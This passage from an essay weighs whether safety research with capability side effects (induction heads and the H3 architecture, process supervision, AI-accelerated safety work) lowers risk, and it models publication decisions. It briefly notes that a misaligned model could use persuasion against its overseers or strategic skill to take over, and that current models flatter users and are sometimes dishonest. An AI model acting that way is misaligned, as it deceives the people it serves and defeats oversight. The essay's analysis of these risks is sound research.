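Fu and colleagues concluded that the older state space models could not remember a token that follows a particular event or compare tokens across a text. They designed the H3 layer to do both. In H3, one state space model keeps the last few tokens, another carries information across the whole text, and multiplication steps compare this stored information with other tokens. The team then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, where lower is better.

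| Model | On its own | With two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 20.6 | |

On its own, H3 almost matched the transformer. The hybrid with two attention layers beat the transformer by one point, and a larger hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer. But Gated State Spaces, which had done badly on both memory tasks, came within 0.2 points of the H3 hybrid once it also had two attention layers. Most of the hybrid's lead over the transformer therefore came from mixing two kinds of layer, and little came from the part that interpretability inspired.

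### What became of the design

H3 was soon out of date. A year later, *Mamba* (2023) described it as the basis of the best-known state space architectures, then simplified it and added a selection mechanism, which makes what a layer keeps or forgets depend on each token. The selection mechanism made the difference on a task that requires copying some tokens and ignoring others. H3 scored 57%, but its structure scored 99.7% with a selective layer, while Mamba's structure scored 56.4% with the old layer. *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey, calls H3 the last and most successful attempt to do without selection.

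The test remained in use after the design was superseded. The Mamba paper used induction heads as one of its two main test tasks, and a Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens solved the task perfectly on sequences of a million. No other method tested could solve it on sequences more than twice as long as those it was trained on.

Very large models now use descendants of this research. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists hybrids from NVIDIA, Tencent and other companies that combine attention with newer layers such as Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. By October 2026, hybrids were the design of choice for frontier models, according to *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Hybrids can need much less training text. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) put Gated DeltaNet into three quarters of the layers of an existing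 model with 7 billion parameters. The hybrid matched the original's score on the MMLU exam with 49% less training text, and its loss on ordinary web text with 35% less.

Most of this would probably have happened without the work on induction heads. Gated DeltaNet extends a layer that other researchers published in 2021, a year before the induction heads paper, and Fu and colleagues credit the key-and-value task to a paper from 2016. Someone trying to fix the memory of state space models could have started from that task.

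In their exchange about side effects on capabilities, Dan Hendrycks told Paul Christiano that he could not name a leading model that interpretability had made more accurate. H3 was not a counterexample, since its largest version had only 2.7 billion parameters. In the comments on *Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post about H3, one researcher likewise replied that no such capability gain had lasted as models grew. That reply is weaker now that hybrids have scaled. Hendrycks's statement also depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* points out that years of studying how attention behaves, including its outliers, led to many fundamental improvements in models. Much of that analysis was informal, but it was still an attempt to understand what models do inside.

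The harm from the induction heads paper can be estimated in days, but only by guessing. Suppose the paper brought good hybrids forward by three months, and they sped up capability research by 2% during those months. Arrival would then come just under two days sooner. If the world is doing 30 units of safety work a year by then, it would lose 0.15 units. If the paper instead brought hybrids forward by a year and the speedup was 5%, arrival would come 18 days sooner and the loss would be 1.5 units. A single influential paper could plausibly contribute 0.15 units to safety, but it is less likely to contribute 1.5, which is as much as the whole world would do in those 18 days.

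### What interpretability has done for safety

The safety benefits have been disappointing so far. In the discussion of H3, one critic of interpretability knew of only one new alignment method it had produced, which changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. Others suggested two more candidates, including a technique for editing facts stored in a model. The critic also thought that papers using interpretability to improve capabilities were better and more numerous than those using it for alignment.

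The findings can also be hard to rely on, which is a problem for an auditor who has to decide whether a model is deceptive. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) argues that people who run safety-critical systems, such as medical AI, make little use of such findings because nobody can certify that they are valid. In one case, two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behavior in a model. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much to compare them.

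Most people in the field defend interpretability research by its possible future benefits, but its harms may also come later. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* names two papers whose developers confirmed that induction heads were a core motivation, and says that interpretability had otherwise caused very few capability gains. But it suggests that a tool's usefulness for capabilities rises with its usefulness for alignment, so the lack of gains may only mean that the tools are still poor. It also says that a few findings will probably have most of the effect, whether good or bad. A record of harmless publications is therefore weak evidence that a paper explaining something fundamental would be harmless too.

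Its advice is to match the audience to the finding. A basic insight into how networks work should go first to a few trusted people. Methods for detecting something in a model, or another example of a known mechanism, can be shared with everyone. Starting with a small audience sacrifices little, because most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community that can read a private draft.

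The researchers it consulted disagreed. One would publish almost everything and thought there were much bigger worries. Another thought that detecting deception might require understanding models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that this understanding could lead to massive capability improvements. He wanted laboratories to set up confidentiality agreements early, because arranging them at the last moment would waste time. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, thought that choosing what to research mattered more than choosing what to publish, and that secrecy would stunt a young field that is badly needed for alignment. Stephen Casper noted that making a model more interpretable usually makes it slightly worse at its task, which lowers c for that part of the field.

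In the discussion of H3, one critic of exploratory interpretability argued that open-ended study mostly turns up results that help capabilities, since those are easier to find and more people are looking for them. He preferred studies of models' values, where any use of the results would probably be for safety. One reply was that this doesn't quite follow. If there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, whereas a first workable approach to a hard alignment problem could matter a great deal. Open-ended work may also reveal problems that nobody knew to look for.

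Both effects look small for work published so far, and I expect neither side of this debate could show otherwise from H3 alone.

### Rewarding the steps instead of the answer

Interpretability researchers didn't set out to improve performance. With feedback on reasoning, better performance was part of the appeal from the start.

One way to improve a language model's math is to have it write many solutions to each problem and train a second model, a verifier, to judge which are likely to be right. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes two ways to train the verifier. Under outcome supervision, the verifier learns from whether each solution's final answer was correct, so a solution that reached the right answer by luck despite bad reasoning counts as a success. Under process supervision, people check every step and the verifier learns to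 predict their judgments.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* gives the safety argument for process supervision. This training rewards a model for reasoning that people have approved, and people are more likely to be able to follow the reasoning it produces. Rewarding only the outcome may encourage a bad process that is harder to scrutinize.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reported the main experiment, in which process supervision beat outcome supervision on difficult mathematics problems even when only the final answer was scored. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* puts the gain at about 8% and notes that collecting the data took a lot of human labor. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had found that the two methods led to similar error rates on grade school problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* attributes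 the difference to scale, since its own results also show little advantage when there are few step-by-step labels.

So at least two teams were working on the method within about a year, which makes its results fairly replaceable. But both effects come from one discovery, so the sign still depends on s and c.

The experiment measured c but not s. A forum post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objects that the results are about getting more capability out of a model and relate to safety only by analogy. The criticism is fair, because a wrong proof in a test set doesn't endanger anyone, and a verifier that detects faulty algebra might not detect a model's hidden goals.

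Feedback from AI assistants raises a similar problem. In Anthropic's constitutional method, a model judges answers against written principles. The same procedure works with principles that ask only for helpfulness, and a commenter under *The case for a negative alignment tax* suspected that leaving out harmlessness would improve capabilities. The essay itself mentions debate research in which more persuasive AI debaters helped weaker models identify the true answer. That improvement in oversight depends on making models more persuasive, and a misaligned model could also use that skill on its overseers.

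### The negative alignment tax

An alignment tax is what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Zero is usually considered the best possible tax, because developers then have no reason to skip alignment. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a negative tax, where alignment makes a system more capable, could be better still. Companies have strong incentives to build more capable AI, so they would adopt alignment methods to compete, whether or not they cared about safety. OpenAI likewise said that process supervision had a negative tax, at least in mathematics, and that this could encourage its adoption.

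The essay's best example is human feedback training, which all the major laboratories use. It quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper in which such training improved large models, while models below about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. The essay also presents "prosocial" designs, which would build concern for others into an AI's reasoning, as a hopeful but speculative idea. Many alignment researchers share the essay's view of research that advances both safety and capabilities. In a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers with grants, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such work.

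However, wide adoption alone doesn't make a method good on net. Suppose a share u of developers adopts it. If its benefits and harms both spread with adoption, it adds u·s to safety and u·c to capabilities, and u cancels out of the ratio. If s and c both equal 1 and the threshold is 3, the method raises risk whether one company uses it or all of them do, and wider adoption raises risk more.

The argument is much stronger if developers would otherwise have reached the same capability by a less safe route. If there was a 90% chance of that, the method adds only 0.1 units of capability in expectation for its one unit of safety, so its effective ratio is 10 and it passes easily. This is close to the essay's view that alignment methods should steer companies away from systems that are capable but unsafe. A defender of a particular method therefore has to show that it replaces something worse,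 not just that it is popular.

One commenter objected that the average effect of alignment work on usefulness is separate from the difference in difficulty between building a friendly powerful AI and a dangerous one. Alignment work could make every product better while the dangerous AI remained easier to build, so a negative tax on average is no reason for optimism about that difference. The essay's defenders accepted the distinction. Another commenter pointed out that a company still gives up capability by choosing the alignment method if the same money would buy more capability elsewhere.

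A third noted that the tax on building a technique can differ from the tax on using it. An agent that stops to consider the consequences of an action could check whether the action will work, whether it is ethical, or both. Once the check for whether an action will work exists, building the ethical check takes almost no extra work. But running the ethical check takes a little longer each time, and a company in a hurry can leave it out.

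### What happened to process supervision

If developers adopt whatever improves performance, step-by-step human feedback should have spread after 2023. The essay took OpenAI's o1 models as the strongest evidence yet for this kind of feedback, citing a fourfold improvement on a hard jailbreak test. But o1 differed from earlier models in several ways, including how long it reasoned before answering, so the improvement doesn't show how much rewarding each step contributed.

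Published research has since moved the other way. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *Save the Good Prefix* that most reinforcement learning for reasoning relies on rewards for the final outcome, and that models that score individual steps are often noisy. Working at Tencent and three universities, they try to make step-level feedback more useful, with the stated aim of improving reasoning. Companies don't publish everything they do in training, so this is evidence about the research literature more than about any particular model.

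A theoretical result also gives developers less reason to pay for human checks. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes is not much harder statistically than learning from steps, because the amount of data needed differs by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps. The paper suggests that any gap seen in experiments probably comes from weak algorithms.

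It also proves that a developer who can check final answers, or let the model finish a solution from any point, can calculate good step scores automatically. Each step's score is its advantage, which is how much it raises the model's chance of finishing correctly. A step that raises that chance from 40% to 70% scores 0.3.

This may be cheaper than paying people to read the steps, and it keeps the capability gain, but it removes most of the original safety benefit because people no longer approve the steps. The calculation gives a high score to any step that leads to a right answer, including one that no human could follow or would approve of. Process supervision with human labels may have had a good ratio of safety to capability, but the automated version, which goes by the same name, could have a poor one.

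### Making AI better at safety research on purpose

Some safety researchers now want to advance certain capabilities deliberately. Greenblatt and Stastny argue that before people hand safety research over to an AI, it must be broadly aligned, good at AI research and good at messy conceptual questions. They want AI to meet these conditions before it reaches more dangerous milestones. Handing over the work is also safer when the models are weaker, so they favor improving the skills that safety research needs while advancing general capabilities as little as possible. They accept that some general acceleration may be unavoidable.

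A project at Redwood Research aims to measure and improve language models' conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions, such as those in philosophy, whose answers nobody can look up. It would do so by elicitation, or getting more out of existing models. Wei Dai has suggested improving AI's strategic competence, so that a model might recognize that rapid self-improvement is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. Dai warns that a misaligned model could use the same competence to take over.

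These proposals share a premise that can be written down. Suppose the better skill makes safety research faster by a fraction x and capability research faster by a fraction y, from now until arrival. If arrival was T years away, it now comes after T/(1 + y) years. With f units of safety work a year before the speedup, the world completes

f·T·(1 + x)/(1 + y)

units by arrival. This is more than f·T whenever x is greater than y. Carey's rule and Gooen and Shovelain's rule, which disagree about so many projects, agree here, because speeding up all safety research by a larger percentage than capability research improves both ratios.

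In a hypothetical case, arrival is three years away, the world does 30 units of safety work a year, and the research speeds up safety work by 10% (x) and capabilities by 4% (y). Arrival comes 42 days sooner, but the world completes 95.2 units of safety work before then instead of 90.

However, x has to be an average over all safety work, some of which AI can't speed up much. Campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new approach, and developing technology to verify how countries use their computing power all take time. If half of all safety work is like this, the average speedup is 5% and the total is 90.9 units, barely an improvement. If 70% is like this, the total falls to 89.1 and the project does harm.

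A critic of these proposals doubts that x is much larger than y. Today's models reason poorly where there is no ground truth, which makes them bad at AI research in general as well as alignment research. Skills also tend to transfer from one task to another. Training models on logic problems has improved their scores on unrelated mathematics tests. Asking a model to "think step by step" looked like a harmless way to get deeper reflection, and it helped lead to the reasoning models that companies now sell. A method for eliciting better philosophy might work just as well for designing experiments, and anyone with an open model could try it.

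The critic grants that skill at philosophy is probably more useful for alignment than for building stronger AI. But it may be impossible to make a model good at philosophy without also making it good at reasoning about messy problems of every kind.

Trust also matters, because people can hand over conceptual research to models only if they believe the results, and current models still flatter users and are sometimes dishonest. If lack of trust is the main constraint, a more capable model adds little to x until someone fixes that problem. Capability researchers can often check an idea by running it, so lack of trust may limit y less. The critic expects general progress to supply the missing skill anyway, since companies want models with good research judgment. If so, the safety gain is highly replaceable, and direct work on alignment is the better choice.

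Defenders sometimes answer that a small safety team is unlikely to advance the frontier when companies have invested billions. This is hard to reconcile with the case for the project, which is that companies have neglected conceptual reasoning and a small team can make real progress on it. If that is true and the skill also helps capability research, then the team has found an easy gain that the companies missed, so the defender has to give up one of these claims.

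Christiano is relaxed about side effects but more cautious about deliberate capability work. He objected to the idea of building bigger models early to study their safety problems, because most of the easy discoveries would still be there later. Researchers tend to overvalue being first to make them. His objection applies less to tools that would speed up safety research, because that research goes more slowly until the tools exist.

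Nobody seems to have measured x and y together. A trial could give one group of researchers the improved model and another the ordinary one, set both groups safety problems and capability problems, and compare how much faster the first group was at each. The hard part would be judging the safety answers, for the same reason that models are bad at producing them. The critic is confident that other safety work looks as promising and carries less risk, but not that these projects do harm on net. Without a measured gap between x and y, the other work seems the more reasonable choice.

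| | Interpretability (induction heads) | Feedback on reasoning steps | Making AI better at safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Added to safety** | Some understanding, few reliable tools | Reasoning that people approve, but with no test of the safety benefit | Not yet measured |
| **Added to capabilities** | Helped inspire H3 and test its successors | About 8% better results in mathematics | Not yet measured |
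| **Would others have done it?** | Probably, somewhat later | Yes, another team already had | Companies probably would |
| **Who used it** | Designers of new architectures | Researchers improving models' reasoning | Potentially anyone with a model |
| **The sign depends most on** | Whether safety teams can rely on its findings before arrival | Whether people, or only final answers, decide which steps are good | Whether it speeds up safety research by a larger percentage than capability research |

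## Deciding when the sign is uncertain

Whether a mixed project lowers risk depends on numbers that remain guesses even after the work is finished. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano could only "wildly guess" that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top 10. Someone choosing a project has to guess its effects before the work starts.

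### Average the effects, not the ratios

Averaging the ratio s/c across the possible outcomes can give the wrong answer. Suppose a project contributes 2 units of safety. It has a 95% chance of contributing 0.1 units of capability and a 5% chance of leading to a breakthrough that contributes 40 units. Suppose also that the exchange rate X, measured here per unit of capability instead of per unit of time, is 1. Each unit of capability then cancels one unit of safety, so the threshold ratio is 1.

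| Outcome | Chance | Ratio (s/c) | Net effect (s − X·c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small side effect | 95% | 20 | +1.9 |
| Breakthrough | 5% | 0.05 | −38 |
| Average | | 19 | −0.095 |

The average ratio of safety to capability is 19 times the threshold, but the project does slight harm on average. A ratio can't fall below zero, so the 5% chance of a breakthrough can only lower the average from 20 to 19, however bad the breakthrough is. If the breakthrough added 4,000 units of capability instead of 40, the average ratio would still be 19. Dividing average safety by average capability avoids this problem. It gives 2/2.095, or about 0.95, which is just under the threshold.

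The result is too close to zero to settle whether the research reduces risk on net. The expected net effect is +0.3 if the chance of a breakthrough is 4% and −0.5 if it is 6%, and nobody can estimate that chance precisely enough to tell the two apart. The value of X matters even more. If the world does 30 units of safety work for every 100 of capability work at arrival, X is 0.3 and the expected effect is +1.4.

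Nate Soares remarks in a footnote that unusual research will probably not bring advanced AI closer, but that it could do so by a lot, because nobody else was about to have the same idea. Mainstream research is more likely to have some effect, but someone else would often have had the same idea a few months or years later. The expected harm can be the same. For example, an unusual idea with a 5% chance of doing 40 units of harm adds 2 units on average if nobody else would have found it. A mainstream idea that is certain to do 4 units of harm also adds 2 on average if others had a 50% chance of finding it anyway. Soares therefore wants both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they publish.

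Ryan Carey's list of worrying cases includes schemes outside the current paradigm and studies of what drives AI progress. These are also kinds of work that could, in rare cases, have a very large effect. Carey adds that such cases make the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's concern for secrecy less unreasonable than it may look. The institute was working on the theory of alignment at the time.

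A breakthrough might also teach people more about safety. Soares gives this as a reason to favor theoretical work on minds and optimization. If such work succeeded so far beyond expectations that it advanced capabilities, it would probably also have solved a good part of the alignment problem. In the example, the project breaks even if it contributes about 4 units of safety instead of 2 when the breakthrough happens. Researchers should therefore estimate s and c together for each outcome.

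### Three rules of conduct

Few people will do this arithmetic for every project, so researchers also argue about general rules. The table applies three of them to four invented projects, with X equal to 1. The "higher standard" requires expected safety to be at least three times expected capability.

| Project | Expected s | Expected c | Net effect | Minimal side effects | Case by case | Higher standard |
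|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test that catches lying | 1 | 0 | +1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A better way to train on feedback | 10 | 2 | +8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| More reliable AI agents | 3 | 2 | +1 | No | Yes | No |
| Unusual theory with a 5% chance of a breakthrough | 2 | 2.1 | −0.1 | Probably | No | No |

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside defend the rule of minimal side effects. They say more than a dozen lines of safety research can make progress without advancing general capabilities. They allow for exceptions if safety research someday can't advance any other way, but they reject working on capabilities for years in order to begin on a safety problem.

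The rule leaves researchers less room for excuses and is easy to check, because another team can rerun the benchmarks. Nobody has to estimate X or guess what rivals would have discovered, so thousands of researchers can follow the rule without agreeing about when advanced AI will arrive.

In the table, though, following this rule means giving up projects worth 9 of the 10 available units. The real loss is smaller if the same researchers can find equally valuable work without side effects. The rule can also miss rare but large effects, since benchmarks don't show what other people will later build on a finding. Anthropic's paper on induction heads would have passed because it didn't make any model more capable, but it helped inspire a new architecture.

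Christiano prefers to judge each case on its details. He doesn't think work on human feedback is automatically good, and wants researchers to explain which important failure their project addresses. He is especially interested in training models to answer correctly when people can't easily judge the answer, and in cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. He also favors deliberately creating small examples of failures that could eventually be catastrophic, in order to study them.

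A researcher who follows this approach would accept the first three projects and reject the fourth, provided the estimates are honest. But the person making them usually wants to do the project. One reader of Soares's essay pointed out that most of the ways research might help alignment lie in the future, so people can argue for almost any conclusion and will tend to decide that their own work is good.

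The dispute over human feedback shows how hard it is to check such judgments later. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka says that before ChatGPT, defenders of this research told him that it wasn't removing an obstacle to selling AI and that it might well not happen without them. He also recalls, though he says he may be misremembering, that Christiano doubted it would have a large commercial effect, reasoning that companies would otherwise already be doing it. Christiano replies that he was always skeptical of the claim that nobody else would do it. If the people involved had written down their estimates of s, c and replaceability beforehand, they could have compared them with what happened.

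### How strong should the case be?

Conjecture wants a much higher standard of proof for advancing capabilities. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* compares advancing capabilities to stealing, which most people think is sometimes justified, but only on much better evidence than a plausible argument. Conjecture gives two reasons for this standard. Investors, journals and the press reward capability gains, so people have strong incentives to find arguments for pursuing them. Any one group can also go ahead without asking the others, so capability work will happen more often than it should.

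The first reason amounts to a correction for bias. If researchers typically overestimate their projects' ratios by a factor of three, they should require an estimated ratio three times the real threshold. If their estimates are unbiased, they would turn down good projects under that requirement, such as the more reliable agents in the table. If they underestimate their ratios, they should require an estimated ratio below the real threshold.

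Rohin Shah answered that incentives often push alignment researchers away from advancing capabilities. Conjecture's description didn't match Shah's experience at DeepMind or at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group. Shah suggested that many alignment researchers feel uncomfortable contributing to a problem that could end humanity, that their friends expect them to work on safety, and that others prefer mathematics or philosophy to engineering. Shah also thought people had put far more effort into persuading safety researchers to be cautious than into persuading them to advance capabilities.

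Conjecture replied that alignment researchers are part of the wider world too. Many work at companies that build advanced AI, and they care about status like anyone else. Another commenter felt drawn to capability work because it is easier to fund and more prestigious, and because it would be nice to believe that the risk is low.

These accounts probably describe different people. An employee whose shares will rise if a product succeeds might overestimate a method's ratio, while a student whose friends would disapprove might underestimate it. A single standard would be too lenient for the employee or too strict for the student. It would be better if somebody with no stake in the project made the estimate, or at least if the standard were adjusted for whoever made it.

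### When any one team can act

Conjecture's second reason is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When several people can each take an action that affects everyone, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic of them judges it worthwhile. Such actions therefore happen too often, even if nobody is selfish or biased.

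Suppose publishing a finding would do 1 unit of harm, and each team's estimate of the value of publishing has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A team that publishes whenever its estimate is positive would mistakenly publish about 16% of the time. With four such teams, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50%. In a model by Bostrom and colleagues, where the possible actions are neutral on average, each of two people should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at more than 1.

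The unilateralist's curse applies to a mixed project when several teams have the same finding or could easily reach it, any of them could publish it, and nobody could take it back. A team in that position should ask why the others have kept quiet. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and assumed that scientists elsewhere were finding the same thing. He first decided to tell nobody. After war broke out he told colleagues, which helped start Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the danger of a German bomb.

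The unilateralist's curse doesn't apply when only one team could produce the finding, though that team can still be wrong. It matters little when a company is about to publish the same result anyway, because one team's restraint would change almost nothing.

Vetoes cause the opposite problem. Suppose publishing a finding would do 1 unit of good, and five reviewers make errors of the same size as before. If each has a veto, the chance that at least one blocks publication is 58%. If they decide by majority vote, the chance of a block falls to 3%. Both figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent. A majority vote would be less reliable if the reviewers all relied on the same forecasts.

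Teams that can't hold a vote can each imagine one and publish only if they think a majority would approve. But safety researchers may misjudge their colleagues. *The case for a negative alignment tax* discusses a survey in which they expected their colleagues to be more hostile to research with capability side effects than those colleagues were. A team imagining the vote might therefore hold back a finding that most of its colleagues would want published.

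Bostrom and colleagues also note that people may already be reluctant to act alone, and that the curse can partly offset this reluctance. The social pressure Shah describes is one source of it. A researcher who already avoids mixed projects for fear of disapproval should be wary of becoming even more cautious to correct for the curse.

### Improving the odds

A team can sometimes publish only part of a project. Suppose 1.5 of the 2 units of safety in the earlier example come from a set of test questions, and all of the capability contribution comes from the training method. Publishing only the questions has an expected value of +1.5, compared with −0.095 for publishing everything. A team can't separate the two effects this way for a method such as training on human feedback, because the same technique produces both.

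Another option is to compare many ideas and choose the one with the best ratio, as *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* recommends. However, researchers have often overestimated the ratio of the idea that looks best. Suppose ten ideas all have a true ratio of 1, and estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The best-looking idea will seem to have a ratio of nearly 3. If the true ratios vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking idea will typically seem to have a ratio of about 4.5 but really have one of about 2.1. Choosing among many ideas still helps, but researchers should lower their estimate for the idea they choose or ask someone else for a new estimate.

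Delaying publication gives a team time to learn more. If a few months of private tests could show whether the breakthrough is real, the team could publish only if it isn't. The expected value would then be +1.8, minus any safety value lost by waiting. Waiting without learning anything is less useful, because others may find both the safety result and the capability result in the meantime.

Outside review can help even if the reviewers are far from perfect. If they stop 80% of the projects that would lead to a breakthrough and mistakenly stop 10% of the harmless ones, the example's expected value rises from −0.095 to +1.2. If they stop only half of the breakthrough projects, it is still +0.7. The review has to happen before the finding spreads, and the reviewers have to keep it confidential.

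### What funders and laboratories have put in writing

Some funders have written criteria that resemble the conditions for lowering risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, comes closest to a ratio rule. It wants significant progress on cooperative abilities relative to progress on abilities that could also do harm. For example, understanding others better can help an AI deceive them as well as cooperate with them, and an AI that can make binding promises can also make binding threats.

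The foundation also asks whether others would do the work anyway. In its call for proposals, *Research Grants 2025*, it says it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results, because such research can usually attract other money. In 2026 it joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in a *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which aims at problems they don't expect market forces to solve.

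In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety in 21 research areas. Its guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP*, applies a similar test in some of them. For research on how models break their rules, the funder prefers cases where a model skillfully pursues a forbidden goal over cases where the model makes a mistake, because the funder expects mistakes to become rarer as models improve. It also invites work on models that do more of their reasoning in readable text, but only if the work goes further than companies already have reason to go.

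These criteria help a funder avoid paying for safety gains that would happen anyway, but they don't limit the harm from a capability gain. A proposal could pass because no company is interested in it yet, which is also when others would be least likely to make the same breakthrough.

An earlier government program had a similar gap. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a 2023 call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation, said that safety takes more than better accuracy and efficiency, and it excluded proposals that would make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance. Hendrycks's side of the debate could welcome that exclusion, but one reader noticed that the wording still allowed a tool for understanding models that would help capabilities more than safety.

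Laboratories also have rules about publication, and Apollo Research describes some of its practices in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). At the leading AI companies, formal review can delay safety findings for reasons unrelated to risk. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports anecdotal evidence from current and former employees that some safety research goes unpublished, partly because of public relations concerns, and that some is held under long embargoes. The post accepts that companies should sometimes withhold results that could also do harm. Outsiders can't tell from a paper's absence whether the company withheld it to prevent harm or to protect its reputation.

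Companies could share such results privately through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. But in the comments on *On closed-door AI safety research*, the post's author regretted recommending the forum without more independent evidence that it works. The companies' full agreement isn't public, so the author couldn't find out whether or how the forum would enforce it.
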